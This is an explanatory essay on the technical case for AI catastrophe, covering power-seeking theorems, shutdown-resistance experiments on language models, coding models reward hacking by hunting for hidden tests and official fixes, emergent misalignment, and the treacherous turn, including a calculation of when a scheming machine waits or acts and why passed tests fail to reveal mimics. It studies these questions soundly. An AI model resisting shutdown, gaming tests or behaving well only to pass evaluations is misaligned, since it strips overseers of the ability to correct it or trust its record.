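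A short horizon works because it reduces what the machine stands to lose. In the table, the machine counts only points from the next hour, so it can lose at most 1 point and will not give up 2 to protect it, even if the entire risk falls within that hour. Discounting the future has a similar effect. If the machine values the final 100 points at less than 20 today, a 10 percent risk of losing them is an expected loss of less than 2 points, so it leaves the door open. The drawback is that a machine that gives no weight to results a week away is of little use for work that takes a week.

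The result changes when the machine is uncertain about its own goal. The machine in the last row is not sure that sorting this mail is its real purpose, and it takes a person reaching for the switch as a sign that something has gone wrong. It then avoids a loss by letting the person switch it off. But if the machine believed that people flipped the switch at random, it would learn nothing about its goal from their doing so, and it would lock the door as before, provided that it still expected finishing the job to be worth more than 20 points. The effect also wears off if the machine becomes confident that it understands its goal better than the people at the switch do.

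### What Turner and colleagues proved

The calculation covers one machine with one goal, but the thesis is about a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result about the Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. The model consists of states and the actions available in each, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each state. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step.

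They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state is

((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over possible reward functions, of (the best total reward obtainable from the state − the reward of the state itself)

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot influence, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move permanently to one other state, the current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

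Turner and colleagues wanted a result about "most" reward functions that did not depend on rewards being random in this particular way, so they took any reward function and considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another region offers, and perhaps more. Each shuffling that favours the smaller region can then be paired with a different one that favours the larger, made by swapping rewards between the regions. So of the shufflings that favour one region over the other, at least half favour the larger.

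Shutdown is rarely optimal in such a count. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or settle permanently in any one of nine other states, and ten different rewards are distributed among the ten states. The off state gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible arrangements. In the rest, an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

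The proofs assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that its policy is optimal, which learned policies rarely are in complicated settings. The result about keeping options open holds for any discount factor but requires symmetries that few environments have. The shutdown result applies more widely, but only to agents that maximize average reward and only where shutdown is a state with no exit. The paper only conjectures that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), relaxed the requirement of optimality and found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter.

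Thorstad objects that these theorems depend on how the modeller counts states. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. It would follow that engineers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

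This objection seems right about the counting, but it does not affect the mail-sorting machine, which would reject Dreamland because no mail gets sorted there. Turner and colleagues showed that resistance to shutdown can arise in a purely mathematical agent with no human-like instincts, which some sceptics had doubted. But a particular trained machine's behaviour depends on the goal its training gives it. As Thorstad points out, a machine that happens to value the off state most will switch itself off, no matter how many shufflings of its values would have made it stay on.

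### Gallow, Tarsney and what the thesis predicts

Gallow models random goals by imagining a superintelligence called Sia and giving each way the world could go a random score for how well it satisfies her. The scores all have the same expected value, and each is independent of the others. Given any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other.

When Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices, he does find three biases. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom thought. And she favours acts that allow her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the milk. Even the bias towards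 later choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she will probably play, because more of her possible plans start that way. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

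Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that nearly all plans may share a first step even if no complete plan is more likely to be preferred than another. If a machine is equally likely to prefer any of 100 plans, and 99 of them begin with it staying on, it will probably stay on. The roulette example also treats everything after the safe option as one outcome, whereas an agent that stays alive usually has more choices to make.

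The more basic reply is that real goals are not random in Gallow's sense. On his assumptions, knowing that a machine likes a world with 1,000 sorted letters is no evidence about whether it would like one with 1,001. Engineers give machines goals that vary smoothly with the amount of something, and for those goals, survival and resources are useful much more often. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow asked critics which probability distribution they would use instead. He had picked the most natural one he could think of. His question is fair, because the orthogonality thesis gives no probabilities. A defender who claims that most machines would seek resources has to get the probabilities elsewhere, presumably from how engineers train machines.

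Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with different mathematics. His agents have random preferences over final outcomes, and he counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and others too. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to if the larger set of distributions extends the smaller in every direction. Survival is usually the more powerful position, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened without it, or do something else.

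But real options rarely contain one another so neatly. Suppose, in an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, that there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is content with every outcome except one prefers the first power, which guarantees it a satisfactory outcome, while the second gives it about a 92% chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second power, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with about 11% under the first. We therefore cannot tell which power an agent would seek without knowing how easy it is to please, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

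Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it most prefers. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of machines with a good chance of such power than that of machines in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things. Premise 5 therefore partly depends on premise 3, because the more easily a machine could overpower everyone, the more safely we can predict that it would have a reason to try.

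He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, all of them have complete power over the order. Conflict begins when they want different things and will not defer to one another.

Some philosophers dispute even the best-supported parts of the thesis. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that any existing account will support Bostrom's argument.

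### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2014 nobody could test any of this on a general-purpose system. Researchers have since tested it on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can carry out tasks on a computer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

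Some leading models did resist shutdown in some versions of the test, and Schlatter and colleagues concluded that the behaviour may be hard to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* offers a more cautious interpretation, in which most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the experiment is strong evidence about cases where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear.

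The rival explanation is that the models were trying to follow ambiguous instructions. A model that has questions to answer and learns that a script is about to interrupt it has to work out whether its users care more about the answers or the interruption. If it decides that they want the answers, it may disable the script out of a kind of obedience. This partly resembles what the mail-sorting machine does, since both remove an obstacle to an assigned task. But the mail-sorting machine would lock the door even if it knew that people wanted it off, while a model that had merely misunderstood would stop once someone explained. Researchers can test which explanation is right by making the request and its reasons steadily clearer and seeing whether the resistance disappears.

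Even resistance that survived such a test would be weaker evidence than the technical case needs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some present systems resist in some situations from the claim that future systems would resist where the result would be a catastrophe for humanity, and asks whether evidence for the first establishes the second. A model that evades a shutdown script to finish a quiz gives up very little by doing so. The experiment does count against the view that only a creature with an evolved fear of death would avoid being switched off, but it cannot show how far a much more capable machine would go.

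The chess programs and spam filters that people knew in 2014 did their jobs and stopped when someone closed them. A listener who hadn't heard any version of premise 5 could reasonably ask why a machine with a harmless job and no malice would ever fight us.

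## Value loading: why it is hard to give a machine the goals we intend

Premise 5 explains what a machine would do to pursue a goal, but not why it would have a goal that people regret. Its makers may well install a bad goal by mistake (premise 6), and the machine's intelligence will not correct that goal (premise 4).

### Would a clever machine see that its goal was foolish?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

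The main argument is that the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. If a programmer reversed a strong chess program's scores for positions, the program would look just as many moves ahead for ways to lose. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run, but he argues that physically possible machines could have arbitrary goals too.

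People usually call a goal foolish when it gets in the way of something they want more. A machine whose only final goal is to count grains of sand has no more important goal for the counting to interfere with. For a truly intelligent machine to see the counting as foolish, as many people first expect it would, there would have to be a standard outside its own goals, such as a moral truth that it would discover and then obey.

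Bostrom replies that if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire, a machine could know the moral truth and be unmoved by it. Even if Hume was wrong, the machine's existing desires might override what it had learned, or it might never form the moral beliefs at all. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day, and though he may be irrational, he could still plan brilliantly.

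These replies work partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence could deny that the sand-counter is intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, identifies a more substantial assumption, that a machine's final goals can be stable and strong enough to override everything else. Bostrom claims only that someone could build such a machine. If a machine's goals changed as it learned, as people's often do, it might abandon a foolish goal, though not necessarily for one that people liked better.

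### How to load a value

According to *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for the LessWrong reading group, Bostrom thinks people will have to solve the value-loading problem because confinement and other limits on what a machine can do are only short-term measures. The timing is difficult because an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any value that people care about, but a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its motives.

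The most direct way to give a machine values is to write them in computer code. Bostrom uses the example of happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for it, so the programmer must define it, and a definition in other human terms, such as enjoyment, only postpones the difficulty. The definition must ultimately consist of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. The programmer also cannot avoid definitions by listing every possible world and giving each one a value, because there are far too many worlds to list.

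With reinforcement learning, nobody has to define happiness. The machine receives a numerical reward for some of its behaviour and learns to get more. The danger is that it learns to pursue the reward itself instead of whatever the reward was for. In the discussion under the following week's notes, *Superintelligence 21*, one reader imagines a person who rewards a machine by pressing a button. A smart enough machine would work out that the button causes the reward and try to steal the button and press it.

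Another approach is to imitate human development. Children seem to start with a mechanism that adds new values as they gain experience, and engineers might build something similar. But a machine that pursues its present values has a reason to disable the mechanism before it adds others. Bostrom thinks one reason people do not disable their own is that they are not much like maximizers of a utility function. Readers in the group suggested simpler reasons, such as that people cannot easily rewrite their own minds and that they underestimate how much their values have already changed.

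Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent still learning its values could also interfere with the process more subtly, by not asking a question or by wording it to get the answer that suits its current values. Starting with no values would not help, because the agent would have no motive to learn. Bostrom also considers giving a machine simple temporary goals and replacing them once it understands enough to have better ones, but it might resist the replacement to protect the goals it already has.

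The last method is to have the machine learn its values from evidence. Bostrom illustrates it with a sealed envelope. The machine's final goal is to do whatever the message in the envelope describes, but it has not read the message and has to work out what it probably says. The machine gives each possible set of values a probability and picks the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = the sum, over possible worlds, of (the probability of that world if the machine takes the action) × (the average value of that world, weighting each set of values by its probability of being the correct one)

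Suppose a machine estimates a 70 percent chance that the message says to protect forests and a 30 percent chance that it says to protect rivers. A dam would be worth 10 points if the goal is to protect forests, but would do 40 points of damage if the goal is to protect rivers. Building it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the machine does not build it. If it can find out what the message says first, it will build only in the first case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. It will therefore find out first, as long as doing so lowers its score by less than 7 points.

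This design also gives the machine less reason to cheat. If its owner calls various actions "friendly", a reinforcement learner may try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, even through trickery. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so it gains no useful evidence by tricking the owner into saying it.

But somebody still has to specify what the clues are about. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining the right values as those a simulated person would report after thinking with the help of enormous computing power. Alternatively, the machine could learn from labelled examples. The reader who imagined the stolen button argues that the problem then comes back, because forcing the owner to say "friendly" fits the examples as well as being friendly does. Another reader replies that this would not happen if the machine understood that friendliness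 causes the label, not the reverse. That seems right, but engineers would have to get the machine to understand this, and the examples alone do not teach it.

### What Musk's spam example shows

Soares writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine will act as its makers programmed it, but that the program may match their intentions poorly. In the extreme case, called perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal as literally worded, but not as its makers meant it. An article on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, retells one of Bostrom's examples, in which programmers want an AI to make people smile. They may imagine it telling jokes, but it could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin.

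Musk's spam filter would be another example. Suppose the filter loses a point for each spam message it delivers. A flawless filter would get the best possible score, 0, but so would one in a world with nobody left to send email. A real filter would let some spam through, so a machine with the power to get rid of the senders would score better by doing so.

The makers would soon notice that the filter could also get a perfect score by deleting everything, and would add to the rule. The table shows the daily score under the original rule and after each of two additions. The ordinary filter in the second row delivers 6 spam messages and deletes 4 genuine ones by mistake.

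| What the machine does | Loses 1 point per spam message delivered | Also loses 1 point per genuine message deleted | Also gains 1 point per genuine message delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters without error | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Filters with a few errors | −6 | −10 | 386 |
| Deletes all email | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| Leaves nobody to send email | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filters with a few errors and writes 10,000 "genuine" emails itself | −6 | −10 | 10,386 |

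The first addition stops the machine from deleting everything, but it doesn't protect the senders, because if the machine got rid of them there would be no emails to delete. The second gives the machine a reason to keep people, at least until it finds that it can write emails that pass its own test for genuine ones. The makers could keep adding to the rule, but they can only close the loopholes they think of, and a more capable machine can find more.

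Musk's example conveys much of premise 6. It illustrates how a harmless instruction could lead a machine without malice to kill people, because what its makers asked for differed from what they wanted. The example also requires a spam filter powerful enough to get rid of humanity. Musk attributed that power to self-improvement, and in Geier's account the spam program improves itself.

But Musk did not explain why the makers could not write a better goal, such as getting rid of spam without hurting anybody. His audience might have concluded that only careless engineers need worry. However, "hurting" and "anybody" need definitions just as much as "happiness" does. Yudkowsky makes this point with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. If the person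 had also asked for her to survive, she might have survived with horrible burns. The wish would still have been incomplete, because people care about a great many things that they would not think to mention.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

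Suppose a machine divides 100 hours of computing time a day between filtering email and backing up people's files. With h hours of filtering, it catches a fraction h ÷ (h + 1) of the spam. At 90 hours it catches 98.9 percent, which leaves 10 hours for backups. At 100 hours it catches 99.0 percent and backs up nothing. A person would give up a tenth of a percentage point of spam to keep the files safe. But if the machine's objective counts only the spam it catches, it will spend all 100 hours filtering, because any improvement in filtering outweighs the loss of every backup.

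The machine cuts backups to zero only because it can use their hours for filtering. If a variable has no effect on the objective, the machine has no reason to move it either way, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asks whether a moderate target would be safer than a maximum. In its example, a machine should make 15 widgets, and its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. Its expected score is then

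−(the variance of v) − (the average of v − 15)²

The machine can make the second term zero by doing its job normally. But random events keep the variance above zero, and the machine can reduce it by building excess capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might get in the way.

This is a weaker incentive than a maximizer has. If accidents give the output a variance of 4, perfect control would gain the machine only 4 points, so a penalty of 5 points for drastic action would deter it. The designer would still have to define drastic action, but a cruder definition might be enough if the machine had so little to gain by evading it.

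### Knowing human values and being moved by them

Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might know what its makers meant in these examples, but knowing this would not change its goal. Yudkowsky's institute observed in a research agenda that people can similarly learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives.

*Superintelligence 20* reproduces a passage in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of human morality. He finds it hard to see why getting the machine to follow that morality would then be difficult. He suggests picking a group of admirable people, all now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One reader answered that if the instruction identified them as the people described in certain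 books, the machine could rewrite the books. Davis's suggestion is still much better than a list of rules, because it uses the machine's own understanding of morality. But it only works if people can still install the instruction once the machine is able to understand it, and Bostrom feared that by then it would be too late.

Others doubt that a machine could know human values thoroughly without having them. An essay published by IEET, building on an argument by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, suggests that a machine very probably has human values if people teach it those values as it develops and it acts on them in a wide range of situations. The argument is most convincing for machines of roughly human ability. It does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, not how a particular machine developed.

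The makers may also not need to load human values in full. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a machine's motives only have to make it behave safely when it actually has the chance to do something dangerous. It could be quite unlike a person and still refuse to seize power. This makes premise 6 less daunting than it looks in Bostrom's discussion of happiness. However, a machine with other long-term aims might still look for the nearest action that its scruples do not rule out.

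### Whether language models refute the argument

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a LessWrong post from that year, argues that this counts against part of the older case. According to the post, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had warned that it would be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and also hard to get a machine to care about that function. GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good.

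The post cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence of what the institute used to think. In the talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room, and Soares called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. The post's author did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He had always distinguished a machine's predictions from its preferences. Human values are complicated, so a lot has to go into the preferences, and he thought this was far harder than getting it into the predictions. Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. That is also easy to do, the critic said, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender of the post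 objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the context, whereas engineers could build a language model's understanding into the machine that makes the decisions.

Whatever Yudkowsky believed, one part of the 2014 argument has not held up well. Bostrom feared that machines might be unable to represent human values until they were too capable for anyone to correct. Language models can represent those values, and engineers can still retrain the models. One of Yudkowsky's allies acknowledged in the same discussion that neither of them had expected machines to become so good with language so early. Programmers no longer have to define happiness in terms of memory registers, so a reader could fairly call that version of premise 6 out of date.

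It is still unclear whether training makes a model care about the values it can describe. Another participant thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is making powerful models keep caring in new situations and under much stronger optimization. Researchers can partly test this by rewarding a model for one thing and seeing what else it learns.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

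Companies train coding models partly by giving them real software problems and rewarding solutions that pass a set of hidden tests. The tests stand in for what people want, a correct repair, and passing them in some other way is called reward hacking. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times on each task. Before the runs, Gui cut off network access and removed the official repairs from the projects' records.

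Nearly every model went looking for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history for later changes, then the raw storage beneath that history, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They rarely did this on easy problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where the answer was within reach and finding it earned the same reward as working it out, which is the spam filter's mistake on a small scale. Gui acknowledges that the evidence is less clear for the mildest cases, because engineers often have honest reasons to look at a project's history.

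A second group of experiments concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 percent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 percent on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

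The difference suggests that the model was learning what sort of author would write such code, as well as how to write it. The 2026 paper supports this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that produces the misbehaviour and was present before the extra training. When the researchers kept this pattern out during training, the broad misalignment did not develop, and when they added it to a model without the extra training, the misalignment appeared. A language model that knows human values well also knows what cruel and dishonest people are like, and a small amount of training can apparently make it behave like them.

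In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training on eight models with 13 datasets. They scored each model by its rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. A model that misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards would score 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear connection to model size. The highest-scoring model had also become less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been plain errors, and the training method may not have reached enough of the lowest-scoring model to change it.

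Most of the models lost little or no measured ability, so lost knowledge probably does not explain their behaviour. This is some evidence that a model's values can change while its knowledge stays much the same. The change can also happen without openly harmful material. Domingues and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, something a company could teach a model by accident.

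It is also hard to keep the narrow lesson while avoiding the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of one such training run but did not find a strong version that learned the task equally well and was better aligned overall.

These results support the central claim of premise 6, that what people reward can differ from what a machine learns to do, even when the machine understands human values. They do not show that good training fails, since Domingues and colleagues found almost no increase in misbehaviour when they trained models on the same prompts with good answers. The effects of bad training can be hard to detect. The models they trained on insecure code gave practically no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original experiment, but in a longer test these models discriminated more than before.

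## Treacherous turns: why good behaviour in tests may prove little

A longer test detected a change that the eight original questions had missed. Engineers can usually deal with such gaps by testing more thoroughly. But thorough testing might not catch the failure described in Premise 7, because the machine behaves well in tests in order to pass them.

### Bostrom's argument in chapter 8

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* considers a natural objection to the rest of the book, that engineers would test an AI in confinement and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answers with a story, which *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. AI systems gradually take over driving cars and operating military drones. Some accidents occur, investigators trace them to errors of judgment, and engineers build smarter systems that have fewer accidents. People conclude, from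 good data, that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The researchers become more confident in its behaviour as its intelligence grows, and they eventually release it, with disastrous results.

The researchers in the story are careful and rely on a real trend, but they wrongly assume that it will continue. The reasoning behind the story has six steps.

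1. The makers have unintentionally given the machine a final goal that they would reject if they knew of it.
2. While the machine is weak, they can switch it off or change its goal, and either would probably stop it from achieving that goal.
3. They are likely to do so if it behaves badly, and to give it more freedom if it behaves well.
4. The machine therefore has an instrumental reason to behave well.
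5. A machine with the goal its makers intended would also behave well, so a good record does not show which kind of machine they have.
6. Once people can no longer stop the machine, it has no further use for good behaviour and pursues its goal directly.

Premise 5 explains why the machine cooperates, and premise 3 why it can stop without risk to itself. Bostrom summarises this as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

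A rough calculation shows when such a machine would act. Suppose it values control of the world at 100 points and everything else at nothing. If it acts today, it has a 10 percent chance of success. If it waits a year, it will have a 90 percent chance, as long as its makers have not replaced it or changed its goal by then. If there is a 20 percent risk that they will, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 points and acting today is worth 10, so the machine waits and behaves well. But if the risk is 95 percent, waiting is worth only 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points, so the machine acts today.

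Bostrom warns against taking this picture of patient plotting too narrowly. A machine might not care about its own survival if it expected its makers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might also behave well at first without any pretence, and that behaviour would still be a poor guide to what it did later. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all three as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

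*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives another reason an AI might cooperate early on without meaning to deceive anyone. The AI may do best by trading with others while it is weak, but may get more by taking what it wants once it is strong.

### What the machine must have

The plotting version of the treacherous turn requires the machine to meet several conditions. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines these conditions for systems trained by rewarding good performance. He calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

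A schemer needs three things that the spam filters of 2014 lacked. The first is a goal that extends beyond the current episode, Carlsmith's term for the limited stretch of time over which training rewards behaviour. A machine that cares only about the current episode has no reason to make sacrifices for anything after it. The second is knowledge of its situation, including the fact that people are training it and how they judge it. The third is enough foresight to work out that good performance now may bring power later.

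Even a machine with all three might not scheme. Carlsmith points out that pretending might not protect the machine's goal, because training could keep changing it anyway. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could harm the machine's performance and so lead training to select against scheming. He is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would give a machine a motive to scheme, while the other goals that fit good performance in training are much more specific. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human system that knows its situation and is trained by standard methods. He therefore doesn't predict scheming, but premise 7 is only that testing may fail.

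A treacherous turn is easy to confuse with other failures. The driverless truck in Bostrom's story crashes because it misjudges something, and a more capable truck would crash less often, whereas a treacherous turn requires a capable machine. Deception also covers much more than treacherous turns. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. A program that misleads an opponent to win a game need not be hiding its goals from its makers. A machine whose only goal is a high score may cheat on a test, but it would reveal the cheating if that raised its score, while a schemer would have a reason to keep it hidden.

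If a machine's goals change as it becomes more capable, it may sincerely share its makers' aims during testing, and someone who could read its goals then would find nothing wrong. In a treacherous turn, the machine's behaviour changes but its goal does not, so inspecting its internal workings might reveal the danger in advance. That would be harder with the AI that wants a happy sponsor, because it has no harmful plan to find until it thinks of the electrodes.

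### How much a passed test is worth

How far a passed test should raise our confidence depends on how often an unsafe machine would pass it too. By Bayes' rule,

probability that the machine is safe, given a pass = (S × s) ÷ (S × s + U × u)

where S and U are the probabilities, before the test, that the machine is safe or unsafe, and s and u are the chances that a safe or an unsafe machine passes.

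Suppose a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before a test, and a safe machine passes 99 percent of the time. If an unsafe machine passes 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the machine is safe to 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. If an unsafe machine also passes 99 percent of the time, a pass leaves the probability at 50 percent.

More tests help in the first case but not in the second, and the makers would not know which case they were in. Suppose they think the machine has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 40 percent chance of being unsafe and clumsy, and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe but good at mimicking a safe machine. For the table, suppose also that a clumsy machine has an independent 20 percent chance of passing each test, while a safe machine or a mimic has a 99 percent chance.

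| Tests passed in a row | Probability of safety if every unsafe machine is clumsy | If every unsafe machine is a mimic | If some are clumsy and some are mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 83% |

In the last column, testing has eliminated the clumsy machines, and further passes add no information. The probability that the machine is safe levels off at 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or 83 percent, while the probability that it is a mimic rises from 10 percent to 17. Failures are much more informative. If the machine fails its first test, the probability that it is safe drops to about 1.5 percent, because most machines that fail are clumsy.

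Passing a badly chosen test can even be evidence of dishonesty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the treacherous turn to Shakespeare's *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom among his three daughters according to how much they say they love him. The two eldest flatter him, then turn on him once they have the land. The youngest, who does love him, refuses to flatter him and gets nothing. If honest daughters pass such a test half the time and false ones pass 99 percent of the time, a daughter's pass lowers the probability that she is honest from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

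Passing tests cannot settle whether a machine has a hidden bad goal, since any amount of good behaviour is compatible with one. One could complain that this makes premise 7 impossible to refute, and that by the same reasoning some AI already in use might be hiding such a goal. The calculation doesn't imply that we should believe this, only that the estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as how people trained the machine, whether it has the abilities that mimicry requires, and what researchers find inside it.

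In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the fairer complaint that people often treat arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed it was likely. Bostrom's story establishes that mimics are possible, but it gives no basis for assuming that one machine in ten is a mimic, or for any other proportion. The ceiling of 83 percent in the table comes from that one-in-ten assumption.

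### Does the technical case need this premise?

Betz had some reason to leave the treacherous turn off his map of Bostrom's argument. The idea does not help explain why a machine would seek power, and Bostrom raises it to answer people who trust testing.

But the technical case depends on the claim that testing may not reveal a bad goal in time, because makers who found every such goal early enough could repair or abandon the machine.

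The treacherous turn is less essential, because it is only one reason to believe that claim. If machines improved fast enough, there might be no time for proper tests. Makers might also release a machine despite worrying results. Bostrom's story includes some pressures that could lead them to do so, such as large industries with a stake in the technology and researchers who have worked towards this moment for most of a century. Someone who thought scheming far-fetched could still accept the conclusion for these reasons, though probably with less confidence.

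### Would clumsy early attempts serve as warnings?

Goertzel calls his alternative to the treacherous turn the "sordid stumble". He expects a machine with bad values to reveal them before it can hide them. Deceiving people consistently is difficult, and a machine will presumably be bad at it at first. The calculation about waiting gives this objection some support. A machine has a reason to act at once if it expects its makers to replace it soon, and with a 10 percent chance of success it will usually fail where people can see it.

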